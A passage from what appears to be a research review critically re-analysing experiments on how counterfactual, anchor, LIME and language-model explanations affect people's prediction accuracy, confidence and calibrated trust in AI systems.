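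About half of the participants used SafeLimit, and the rest used ChemSafe, a fictional app that decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe had the same numbers and rule under different names. For example, a person's weight became an "occupational exposure limit" and units of alcohol became pH. People therefore had much less knowledge to bring to the ChemSafe task.

In Experiment 1, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy. It also made no significant difference to their confidence, which is mildly reassuring given their preference for counterfactuals. But every participant saw one type or the other, so the experiment can't show whether explanations made people more confident than they would have been with none.

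Accuracy may have been so similar because of how the explanations were worded. Warren and colleagues' counterfactuals gave a figure, such as 3 units instead of 4, whereas Celar and Byrne's said only that the result would have changed if the person had drunk "fewer units". The matching causal explanation said that the person was over the limit because they drank "many units". Neither explanation shows where the limit lies, so participants had little reason to predict better after one than after the other.

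The other experiments changed the question, the app or both. In Experiments 2 and 3b, participants imagined that the data described their own situation and said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. In Experiments 3a and 3b, the app always made the wrong decision, and its explanations were correspondingly wrong. For example, an explanation might imply that drinking less would have put someone over the limit.

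| Experiment | What people judged | App's decisions | Agreed with app: alcohol | Agreed with app: chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the app would decide | right | 66% | 56% |
| 2 | What they would do themselves | right | 63% | 57% |
| 3a | What the app would decide | wrong | 42% | 52% |
| 3b | What they would do themselves | wrong | 43% | 53% |

In all four experiments, people were more confident about alcohol, the more familiar subject, than about chemicals. The more confident group was more accurate than the other group when the app was right, but less accurate when the app was wrong.

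### What "accurate" means when the app is wrong

Celar and Byrne count an answer as accurate if it agrees with the app. This is the right standard for Experiment 3a, because participants had to predict what the app would decide. If the app gave the wrong verdict on a drinker, a participant who predicted the correct verdict had misjudged the app.

In Experiment 3b the same standard is misleading. Participants were deciding whether to drive, and the app was always wrong, so the 57% of decisions about alcohol that disagreed with it were correct. The low "accuracy" of 43% means that people often ignored bad advice. Their higher confidence about alcohol was partly justified, since they knew something about it.

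Experiment 3a shows overconfidence without needing to convert its five Likert ratings into percentages. Participants chose between two answers, so they should have been at least 50% sure of each choice, but their predictions about the alcohol app were right only 42% of the time. They must therefore have been overconfident by at least 8 percentage points on average.

Participants had some reason to be confident, because people reasonably expect an app to be designed to give correct answers, and no company would sell one that was wrong every time, as Celar and Byrne acknowledge. They suggest that participants were rating their confidence in their own knowledge of alcohol rather than in their understanding of the app. If so, participants seemed overconfident partly because they were answering a different question from the one they were asked.

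Comparing Experiments 1 and 3a gives an estimate of how much people learned from the 16 examples. Predictions about alcohol matched the formula 66% of the time after correct examples and 58% of the time after wrong ones. If correct and wrong examples have equal and opposite effects, the correct examples added about 4 points, and prior knowledge accounted for the other 12 points above chance. For chemicals, the figures are 56% and 48%, which again gives about 4 points for the examples but only 2 for prior knowledge. The estimate is crude because the experiments had different participants, but it suggests that people who predicted the alcohol app well were mostly using knowledge they had before they saw any explanations.

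The cases were also difficult. Celar and Byrne chose cases in which the person's estimated blood alcohol was between 0.06% and 0.09%, close to the legal limit of 0.08%, so they didn't test whether participants could tell a sober driver from a very drunk one. The 66% figure may therefore understate how well people can predict a simple model.

### Deciding for oneself

Celar and Byrne found counterfactuals more effective than causal explanations only in Experiment 2, where participants made better decisions about their own behaviour after counterfactuals. This would fit with the way people use "if only" thoughts to plan what to do next time. But the advantage was uneven across the 16 cases, with counterfactuals leading to better decisions on eight and worse ones on six.

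Judging by the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals, the counterfactual group was about 15 points more accurate when it was safe to go ahead and 8 points less accurate when it wasn't. This is what we would expect if the group had simply become more willing to say yes. By the same estimates, it was willing to drive or handle the chemical in about 12% more of the cases overall, but its accuracy was only 3 or 4 points higher.

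Celar and Byrne instead think the pattern arises because people learn most from explanations that mention a bad outcome, as a counterfactual about a safe case does ("would have been over the limit") and a causal explanation of an unsafe case does. Both accounts fit the data. Either way, overall accuracy doesn't show that people who saw counterfactuals were more willing to drive when over the limit than people who saw causal explanations, and they were no less confident in their decisions.

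### Regions and points

VanNostrand and colleagues tried to keep participants' prior knowledge from affecting their loan experiment. Some of the explanations recommended surprising changes, such as a lower income and a larger loan, and the researchers told participants to set their expectations aside. Of the 252 participants, 125 saw point counterfactuals and 127 saw regions. Within each group, the explanations appeared as a table of numbers, a sentence or a set of number lines.

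Participants answered twelve questions, four of each type:

- Which of two changes is more likely to get this application approved, or would neither help?
- How likely is the algorithm to accept this new applicant? The four options ran from "very likely to be rejected" to "very likely to be accepted".
- This application has been approved. Which of its four features, if changed slightly, is most likely to lead to a rejection?

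VanNostrand and colleagues measured confidence by counting how often participants chose a "very likely" option rather than a "somewhat likely" one in their four predictions about new applicants. They measured subjective understanding by adding up participants' agreement with five statements, such as "I understand the criteria for loan approval".

| Average | Regions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 12) | 9.24 | 5.46 |
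| Subjective understanding (of 25) | 18.33 | 13.49 |
| "Very likely" predictions (of 4) | 2.17 | 1.31 |

The people who saw points got only about one more question right than they would have by guessing. Guessing would give about 4.3 correct answers, assuming that either "likely to be accepted" option counted as correct for an approved applicant.

Part of the reason is that a point counterfactual often doesn't contain the answer when, as here, new applicants match only some of the recommended values. Participants had no "cannot infer" option, so they had to guess. In written comments, 45 of the 125 described judging by distance, which is not a reliable guide, and one of them wondered whether the figures were "close enough".

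People shown regions could often get the answer directly from the explanation, and 59 of the 127 described checking whether an applicant's values fell inside the ranges. The questions about small changes suited them especially well, because the researchers had written those questions by moving one value close to the end of its range. Some participants inferred more than the explanation supported. One assumed that an applicant who met most of the ranges was "fairly likely" to be approved, although the guarantee applies only to applicants who meet all of them.

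The experiment is good evidence that applicants can use a region, and that a point leaves many of their questions unanswered. It is weaker evidence about whether people understood the model, because every question came with its own explanation. Participants could do well by reading each explanation carefully, without remembering it for later questions, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants had to predict new cases from what they had learned. Röber and colleagues also studied interval counterfactuals, but tested whether people followed the model rather than whether they could predict it.

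### Did confidence match understanding?

The people who saw points chose "very likely" for about a third of their predictions, compared with just over half among those who saw regions, so they showed some awareness that they had less information. VanNostrand and colleagues also found that participants' confidence and subjective understanding both predicted their scores, together accounting for 24% of the variation (R² = 0.24). They concluded that participants accurately recognised their increased ability.

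A correlation can't establish calibration, and neither can comparing the average scores here. The point group scored 46% on the test and 54% on subjective understanding, while the region group scored 77% and 73%. These differences don't show that the first group was overconfident by 8 points or the second underconfident by 4, because agreement with five statements isn't an estimate of one's test score.

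The correlation itself may owe a lot to the difference between the two groups. The reported statistics fit a regression with only two predictors, confidence and subjective understanding, so it apparently did not take account of which explanation people saw. Regions raised scores, confidence and subjective understanding. If we pool the two groups, these measures will be correlated even if, among people who saw the same type of explanation, the confident ones did no better than the rest. In that case,

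r(confidence, score) = r(type, confidence) × r(type, score)

where r is a correlation and "type" is whether the person saw a region or a point. From the reported averages and standard errors, the correlation with type is about 0.67 for the score, 0.37 for confidence and 0.44 for subjective understanding. The pooled correlation with the score would then be about 0.25 for confidence and 0.29 for subjective understanding, and the two measures together would have an R² of about 0.13.

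So roughly half of the reported 0.24 could come from the explanations rather than from people's ability to judge their own performance. The other half suggests that, among people given the same type of explanation, those who felt surer probably scored somewhat higher. Repeating the regression with explanation type as a third predictor would give a better estimate of how much higher.

The confidence measure also overlaps with the score, because it comes from four of the twelve scored questions. Someone who found those four easy would tend to do well on both measures, however they found the other eight. It is also unclear whether "very likely" always meant "I am very sure". The participant who matched applicants to ranges seems to have used it to mean that an applicant met all of the ranges.

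Subjective understanding predicted people's scores better than confidence did when both were measured in standard deviations, judging by the p-values (about 0.0000000001 for subjective understanding and 0.0001 for confidence). VanNostrand and colleagues call confidence the stronger predictor because each extra "very likely" answer went with 0.54 more correct answers, compared with 0.19 for each extra point of subjective understanding. But one step on the four-point count of "very likely" answers is a much bigger change than one step on the 25-point scale of subjective understanding.

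Another result suggests that people can get better at predicting a model without becoming more confident. Regions made people more confident than points did when the explanation was a table or a sentence, but not when it was a set of number lines. The format had no reliable effect on how much regions improved scores. With number lines, people who saw regions therefore understood much more than those who saw points, but they weren't noticeably surer of their predictions.

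A simpler analysis would compare how often the "very likely" and "somewhat likely" predictions were correct for each type of explanation. The 252 participants made four predictions each, which gives 1,008 answers. The comparison would show whether people were surer when they were right, but not whether they were overconfident.

### Letting people decline to answer

Ribeiro and colleagues studied anchors, which are rules that specify when a model's output will stay the same. They asked 26 students who had taken, or were taking, a machine-learning course to predict what several models would do with new cases. They told the students to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

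Students tried to predict the output of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, first without an explanation and then after seeing one. The explanation was either an anchor or the output of LIME, a popular tool that gives each feature a positive or negative weight in a given case. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Explanation | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct, of all cases | Wrong, of all cases |
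|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 44% | 36% |
| One LIME explanation | 89% | 68% | 61% | 28% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% | 0% |

Without an explanation, the students answered four-fifths of the questions and did little better than chance. They were supposed to answer only if they were very confident, which surely means more than 55% sure, so this is fairly clear evidence of overconfidence. It would be clearer if we knew that the students had taken the instruction seriously. Ribeiro and colleagues don't mention any penalty for a wrong answer, and students may be used to guessing when a test allows it.

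After one LIME explanation, the students answered even more often and were wrong about a third of the time. After one anchor, they answered less than half of the questions but made no mistakes. They made no more correct predictions with the anchor than with no explanation, but they were better at telling which cases they could predict. Someone who values correct answers and doesn't mind mistakes would do better with LIME here, but a loan applicant, for whom a mistake could be costly, would probably prefer the anchor.

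LIME did better on a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. After one explanation, students were right 98% of the time with either method, but those who had seen LIME answered more than twice as many questions (55% compared with 25%). After a second LIME explanation, students answered slightly more questions (63%), but their accuracy dropped to 73%. On the income model, a second LIME explanation raised accuracy from 68% to 90%. Each figure is based on about 130 test cases, and students had only one or two explanations to learn from, so the results may depend a lot on which explanations they saw.

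The study didn't include counterfactuals, but a point counterfactual has the same unclear coverage as a LIME explanation.

The students were mostly right about which explanations helped them. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked, 24 of the 26 said they would be more precise with anchors. The other two chose LIME, although they had been more precise with anchors.

### Explanations that seem clear

People may also find an explanation clear without doing any better at the task. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about short stories, with suggestions from a virtual agent. One group saw no explanations for the suggestions, and seven others each saw a different type. The counterfactual explanations gave the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change for that answer to be the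 best.

Participants then rated the explanations on 30 statements, with a maximum total of 210. Counterfactuals averaged 177, significantly more than the 158 for no explanation. Explanations that gave the probability of each answer had the lowest average, 145. But the eight groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they got right, how much they trusted the agent or how often they took its advice.

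Across all participants, the correlation between ratings of how clear the explanations were and the number of correct answers was 0.15. The ratings therefore account for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy, although Silva and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. Each group had about 36 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences between types of explanation, but it was unlikely to miss a close relationship between ratings and accuracy.

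The design may have weakened that relationship. The agent gave the wrong answer to five of the 14 main questions, and the researchers wrote an explanation to support each wrong answer. Clear and convincing explanations would have helped people on the other nine questions but misled them on these five.

The study also provides little evidence about whether people could predict the agent. Participants rated a statement that they could have applied the agent's reasoning to new problems, but they never had to try. They could hardly have done so, because their instructions said that a different agent was advising them on each question. The ratings are best read as opinions about the explanations, and the study did not test whether those opinions were right.

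### More recent findings

In *Imaginative Thought*, Byrne (2026) reviews the research on counterfactuals and reaches much the same conclusion as the earlier experiments. People rate counterfactual explanations as more helpful than other types. They predict an AI system better with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but causal explanations help just as much. That last claim is slightly stronger than Warren and colleagues' results support, since their causal group did not do significantly better than the group with no explanations.

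The review also describes newer experiments on whether counterfactuals persuade people to change their minds. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One was certain to save 200. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the risky one when equivalent outcomes are described as lives lost.

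After participants made the usual choice, either an AI system or a human expert recommended the opposite. About half switched when the recommendation came from the expert, but only a fifth to a quarter did when it came from the AI system. When the AI system added a counterfactual explanation, for example that previous outcomes would have been worse with the other programme, between a third and nearly a half switched. A causal explanation, that the outcome had been good because of the recommended programme, did not seem to have this effect.

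Counterfactuals can therefore be more persuasive than causal explanations even when they don't lead to better predictions. But the people who switched shouldn't be called overconfident in the AI system, because both programmes save 200 people on average and neither choice was a mistake. The counterfactual also gave participants information about how the alternative would have turned out in earlier cases, which was a good reason to switch if they believed it.

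## Ratings of trust compared with the model's accuracy

Someone may be able to predict exactly what a loan model will decide without knowing whether it is right about who repays. To find out whether people trust a model too much, a researcher has to compare their trust with how often the model is correct. This is easy if people estimate the model's accuracy as a percentage, but much harder if they rate their trust on a Likert item, such as a scale from 1 to 10.

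### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how people's trust in a model depends on its stated accuracy on held-back data and on the accuracy they observe themselves. Participants read about someone who had been on a speed date, then predicted whether that person wanted to see their date again. After seeing a model's prediction, they could change their answer. In the first experiment, 1,994 people did this for 40 dates. The instructions gave the model's accuracy as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or didn't mention it. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had predicted 80% of the first 20 dates correctly.

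The models made identical predictions for these 40 dates, so only the stated accuracy could have caused differences in trust between the groups. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model during each half. Stated accuracy accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust before the feedback and less than 1% after it. Because participants gave both ratings after the feedback, it may have affected their memory of how much they had trusted the model at first.

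Two further experiments varied the observed accuracy. Whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90% still significantly affected people's trust when the model had been right every time, but no longer did when it had been right only 55% of the time. Observed accuracy affected trust whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

So trust moves in the right direction, but perhaps not by the right amount. The stated figures came from tests on 500 people, whereas 16 correct predictions out of 20 are compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Someone who knew this and thought the 20 dates were typical could pool the two results. For the model with a stated accuracy of 90%, the pooled accuracy is (450 + 16) / 520 = 89.6%, almost unchanged.

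Participants knew only that the test data set was "large", but they seem to have given the 20 dates too much weight. That much weight would be reasonable if they doubted that the stated accuracy applied to these dates, since a model's accuracy in use can differ from its accuracy on held-out data. Yin and colleagues nevertheless warn that a few early mistakes may make people lose trust in an accurate model.

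People can also base their trust in a model and their beliefs about its accuracy on different evidence. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that the level of a model's confidence scores significantly affected how accurate people thought it was. In their supplementary results, confidence level accounted for about 11% of the variation in those beliefs and none of the variation in self-reported trust. Stated accuracy accounted for more of the variation in trust (3.5%) than in beliefs about accuracy (1.6%). A high trust rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone overestimates how often the model is right.

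### Trust in a skin-cancer classifier

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, made the comparison with accuracy more directly. They recruited 418 people in the UK, with a mix of ages, sexes and regions similar to the population's. Each participant judged 15 predictions by a classifier that distinguishes melanomas from ordinary moles. For each one, they saw the following:

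- a picture of the skin lesion
- a melanoma score from 0 to 100
- a reliability score, based on how well the image fitted what the classifier had seen in training
- a map of the areas of the image that had most influenced the prediction

Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The 10% who best estimated the classifier's accuracy across the 15 cases earned a £1.50 bonus, which gave people a reason to be careful without rewarding high or low trust.

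Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases. The paper doesn't list the classifier's accuracy on each set, but every set contained at least one missed melanoma and one false alarm, so the classifier was right about at most 13 of the 15 cases (87%). The researchers also included a confident mistake in each set, and some cases in which the scores and the map conflicted. The sets were therefore probably harder for the classifier than a random sample would have been.

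Trust and trustworthiness ratings both averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimated accuracy averaged 0.72. Five groups of participants each read a different introduction to the classifier. In all five, average trust did not differ significantly from the classifier's accuracy on the cases they had seen, and the same was true of estimated accuracy in four. The classifier's average accuracy on those cases was therefore probably near 70%. Participants were not simply repeating the overall accuracy stated in the introduction.

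This is evidence against the idea that people always trust AI systems too much. But Ventura and colleagues warn that the match may be due to chance. They compared each rating with six benchmarks, which made it more likely that at least one would be close. One of the other matches seems meaningless. The average score on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in AI was 0.73, and in four groups the score did not differ significantly from the classifier's recall, the share of melanomas that it caught. There is no reason for agreement with statements about trust to equal that share.

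An average can also be accurate when individual errors are large. Participants' average trust ratings had a standard deviation of 0.13, so if the ratings are roughly normally distributed, about a third of participants were more than 0.13 above or below the overall average. Many of them probably trusted the classifier much more or much less than its performance justified.

### Whether ratings followed the cases

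If participants noticed how well the classifier was doing, those who saw a more accurate set should have trusted it more. Ventura and colleagues believe that participants did notice. The set each participant saw explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, but on average about 31% of the variation in calibration, which the researchers measured as the distance between a trust rating and a benchmark such as accuracy.

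However, this pattern is closer to what we would expect if people had *not* noticed. Suppose the classifier is right 60% of the time in one set and 75% in another, and everyone gives a rating of 70% in both. Their ratings are off by 10 points in the first set and 5 in the second, so the set explains all of the variation in calibration and none of the variation in trust. If people had adjusted their ratings perfectly, to 60% and 75%, the set would explain all of the variation in trust and none in calibration.

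The actual result lies between these extremes, but the set explained much more of the variation in calibration than in trust. Average trust also differed little between sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, whereas one more correct prediction in a set of 15 raises its accuracy by almost 7 points. People may have picked up something about the quality of the predictions, but the study doesn't show that their trust followed it closely.

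People's ratings did not steadily improve over the 15 cases either. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or 3 points in all. When the analysis took account of the introduction, the estimated slope was about the same size but less certain, and the trend was no longer significant. Ventura and colleagues also tried to analyse how calibration changed over time, but could not get reliable results from their statistical models.

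Ventura and colleagues' participants didn't find out which predictions were right, so it would have been surprising if their calibration had improved much. They could only compare the picture with what they had learned about melanomas and look for disagreements between the scores and the map. Yin and colleagues' participants, by contrast, learned the model's accuracy after 20 cases and changed their trust. Ventura and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that people don't quickly learn how accurate a model is by using it without feedback, but it provides little evidence about what they could learn from outcomes.

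The three slider ratings were highly correlated (0.93 for trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 for trustworthiness and accuracy, and 0.87 for trust and accuracy), so separate questionnaire items on these subjects may not measure separate things. By contrast, the set of cases explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores on the 30-item questionnaire. People's general tendency to trust AI, measured before they knew about the classifier, strongly predicted those scores, so a questionnaire like this may reflect the person more than the model they have just used.

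### Overestimating language models

Studies of language models have found clearer overconfidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants saw the model's answer and explanation but not its confidence score, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers.

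GPT-3.5 answered 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and PaLM2 answered 50%. People gave many high ratings to answers that were much less likely to be correct than the ratings suggested. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's expected calibration error was about 0.29, meaning that their confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average.

People were also poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging answers on it. With the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC of participants' ratings was between 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' confidence scores. So the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations failed to convey it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training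 on human preferences may favour long and convincing explanations. Another possibility is that models produce text that fits the answer they have already given.

In a second set of experiments, people were more confident in answers with long explanations (about 65 to 115 words) than in answers with short ones (about 25 to 35 words), and least confident when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons.

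The 29-point gap depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence scores, so they included more low-confidence questions than a random sample would have. As with the quiz questions about cities, this makes the gap a poor estimate of how much people overestimate language models in everyday use. The models are also several generations old. If people were just as confident in a more accurate model, they would be less overconfident.

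The poor discrimination is harder to explain away, because the model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better on the same questions. But participants could hardly have judged the answers by their content. When they had to give their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time.

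The difference from Ventura and colleagues' results may be partly due to the information people had. Participants in the skin-cancer study received a melanoma score, a reliability score and the classifier's overall accuracy. Those who judged the language models had to rely on the wording of the explanation, which was usually confident.

### Explanations of a system that cannot see colour

An explanation might help people notice when a system has a fault. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested this with systems that answer questions about pictures. For half of the items, they removed the colour from the picture before giving it to the system. Participants always saw the colour version and did not know about the change. In one example, a system asked what season a photograph showed answered "summer" when given the colour version and "fall" when given the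 version without colour. It explained the second answer by saying that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although it had received no information about colour.

The researchers used only items that the system had answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw explanations. For each item, both groups rated how strongly they agreed that the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, that it understood the scene, and that it was competent overall. The table gives the average ratings for the greyscale items, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

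| What people rated | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognises materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Competent overall | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colours, which should have stayed the same or fallen because the systems had no colour information. Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations create an illusion of competence, and the rise in the colour rating supports this. The rise in the other ratings may have been partly justified, since the systems could still detect shapes, and an explanation that correctly mentioned a cylinder would be evidence of this.

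Even with explanations, the average ratings were below the midpoint of the scale. People could see that the answers were wrong, and they generally disagreed that the system was competent. The explanations made them less critical of the failing system but didn't convince them that it worked. A misleading explanation might do more harm to a bank applicant, who usually can't check whether the bank's prediction about them is correct, but this study didn't test that.

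Each participant also saw a mixture of systems, with and without colour, but the instructions described them as one AI system. Someone who had just seen the AI identify a yellow cylinder correctly had a good reason to doubt that it was colour-blind. This would affect both groups equally, so it can't explain why explanations raised the ratings, but it makes the correct rating harder to determine.

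### Choosing between two models

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) used a less demanding test of calibrated trust, whether people trust a better model more than a worse one. This tests whether people can tell the better model from the worse one, because they could pass while trusting both far too much.

The 196 participants imagined that they were choosing an algorithm to recognise handwritten digits. They first compared an algorithm that had 99% "test accuracy" and 80% "validation accuracy" with one that had 95% and 90%. They trusted the second more. The researchers had hoped for this result because a large drop between the two figures suggests that a model has memorised its examples. This reasoning would make sense if the first figure described accuracy on the training data, but "test accuracy" normally means accuracy on new data,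 so a participant who knew the term might have had good reason to prefer the first algorithm.

About half of the participants then saw explanations from Unsupervised DeepView, a tool that combines a global explanation with local ones. The global explanation was a map of the whole dataset, coloured to show where the model was certain or uncertain. The local explanations were a selection of individual digits with the same labels. Participants placed significantly more trust in the model with fewer uncertain points. Newen and colleagues take this as evidence that the tool supports calibrated trust.

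But the two models had the same stated accuracy, and a model can appear certain without being right. A better check was whether the model labelled badly written digits as uncertain and clear ones as certain. When asked what they based their trust on, 36 people mentioned the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 mentioned whether the labels on individual digits made sense. The first group favoured the model the researchers considered better, but they would also have favoured a model that was wrongly certain about everything.

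The tool did not make people more satisfied or trusting than accuracy figures alone. Average mistrust was slightly higher with the tool. Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.07 is above their threshold of 0.05. Some participants found the map's background colours confusing. These results suggest that more explanation doesn't always increase trust, particularly when people find the explanation hard to read.

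### Explaining the model confidence score with counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also explain how sure a model is. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) searched for changes to a case that would raise or lower the model's confidence score without changing the predicted class. For example, a model predicted that a 63-year-old service worker earned less than $50,000, with a score of 57.8%. If the worker had been a manager, the model would have made the same prediction with a score of 30.1%.

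The researchers tested these explanations on 180 people, half with a model that predicted income and half with one that predicted whether employees would leave their jobs. One group saw a table of counterfactual examples, another saw a graph of how the score changed with a single feature, and a third saw no explanation. In each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. They gained a point for a correct answer, lost two for a wrong one, and could say they didn't have enough information.

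Both kinds of counterfactual improved people's scores and raised their trust in the model. The better scores are unsurprising, because the explanations often contained the answer and the group without explanations had little information to use. The increase in trust is harder to justify, because all the groups saw the same predictions from the same model, so its accuracy was the same for everyone. Le and colleagues did not compare trust with accuracy. The increase may have been an improvement if the group without explanations trusted the model too little, but if that group already trusted it too much, the explanations made the problem worse.

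Seeing how the score changes gives some evidence about a model. If a model became more confident that someone had a low income when their education increased, we would have reason to suspect a fault, so a more sensible pattern might justify a little extra trust. But a model can respond sensibly to each feature and still be wrong about many people. In the income task, people who saw graphs trusted the model more than those who saw tables, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. With only 30 people in each group, a small difference could have gone undetected, so the people who saw graphs may have understood slightly more. Some of their extra trust may also reflect a preference for graphs.

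The confidence score was also easy to misread. Le and colleagues introduce it as the chance that the prediction is correct, but in the experiments it was the difference between the probabilities of the two classes. A score of 57.8% means that the model gave its prediction a probability of 78.9% and the alternative 21.1%. The manager's score of 30.1% makes the prediction look more likely to be wrong than right, but the model gave it a probability of about 65%. Someone who took these scores literally would think that the model was much less confident than it was.

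Participants' written reasons show other mistakes. In the employee task, some assumed that the score rose steadily with job level because the table showed job levels as numbers. Others chose the case that looked most like an example. One participant saw that the score was highest at a daily pay rate of 400, so they chose 247 over 200 and 201, even though lower rates made the model more confident.

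Some of the responses that Le and colleagues treat as limitations of the explanations were sensible, because the participants had recognised that a local explanation may not hold elsewhere. One participant saw an explanation about a sales representative and doubted whether it applied to a lab technician. Others were unwilling to guess what happened beyond the range of the graph. The models were logistic regressions, so the trends did continue, but the explanations didn't include this information.

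### Telling people about a model's limitations

One way to try to reduce excessive trust is to tell people what a model can't do. Ventura and colleagues tested this with their five introductions, four of which included examples of the classifier's output. The last also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. The averages below come from the paper's regression coefficients.

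| Examples in the introduction | Trust | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 69% |
| Two confident predictions | 70% | 70% |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71% | 73% |
| One of each | 71% | 72% |
| One of each, and the effect of small distortions | 73% | 75% |

Only disclosing the limitation reliably affected trust, and it did so in the case-by-case ratings but not in the general questionnaire. People who learned about the limitation trusted the classifier more than those who saw no examples, perhaps because they found the openness reassuring or because they knew more about the classifier. If the classifier's average accuracy on the cases they saw was about 70%, the increase did not bring their trust closer to its accuracy.

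The effect may not have come from learning about the limitation, because that group also saw two examples and the comparison group saw none. The fairest comparison is with the people who saw the same kinds of examples without the distortions. Their ratings were only 2 or 3 points lower, and the difference was not significant. The study therefore gives little evidence that a general warning reduces overconfidence.

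*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

Information about individual answers looks more promising. Steyvers and colleagues had the language models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence changed accordingly for every model and type of question. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence score, such as "I am not sure" for a low score. For these responses, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

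This was a simulation, because the participants saw all three wordings regardless of the model's confidence score. People who knew the wording was informative might pay more attention to it and do even better. They might also learn to ignore it if answers worded with "I am sure" were often wrong. The remedy depends on the confidence score being a good guide to accuracy. If it isn't, the same change in wording could make people confident in wrong answers.

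Better calibration did not improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell when the model was probably wrong but didn't know enough to correct it. A loan officer who sees "I am not sure" could at least ask for more documents.

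## When people follow the model: evidence from decisions

Many researchers ask people how much they trust a model and also look at whether people follow it. Following a model makes sense only when it is more likely to be right than the person would be alone, so records of behaviour are useful only alongside records of whether the model and the person were each right.

### Measuring reliance

The agreement fraction is the share of a person's final decisions that match the model's output. It includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the model. To identify these cases, many experiments have participants answer alone, then show them the model's advice and let them change their answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which participants change to the model's answer. Other experiments measure delegation, in which participants choose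 whether to make the decision themselves or leave it to the model.

A study's result can depend on when participants see the model's advice. Reviewing earlier work, Cau and Spano (2025) explain in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* that people who see the advice immediately may anchor on it, whereas answering first may make them think harder.

None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use two that do:

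relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Someone who handles every disagreement perfectly scores 1 on both measures. A simpler approach is to report how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose three loan officers each decide 100 applications with a model that gives the right advice on 70 of them.

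| Officer | Followed the model | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 70 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 90 |
| Ben | 80 | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 62 |
| Cleo | 60 | 55 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 80 |

Ana and Ben have the same reliance rate, but only Ana can tell good advice from bad. Cleo relies on the model less than Ben does and makes better decisions. If an explanation raised Cleo's reliance from 60% to 80%, the reliance rate wouldn't show whether she had become more like Ana or more like Ben.

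If Ben followed the model every time, he would make 70 correct decisions, more than he makes now. By the usual definition, he would then be overrelying on every wrong output, but he cannot tell which outputs are wrong and does worse when he tries. A high rate of following wrong advice is therefore not always a sign of bad judgment.

### Delegating house prices

Röber and colleagues used delegation in their experiment with 236 people, who estimated the prices of Dutch houses with the help of a random forest. Participants saw no explanation, feature importance scores from SHAP, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at €50,000 less. The experiment had three parts:

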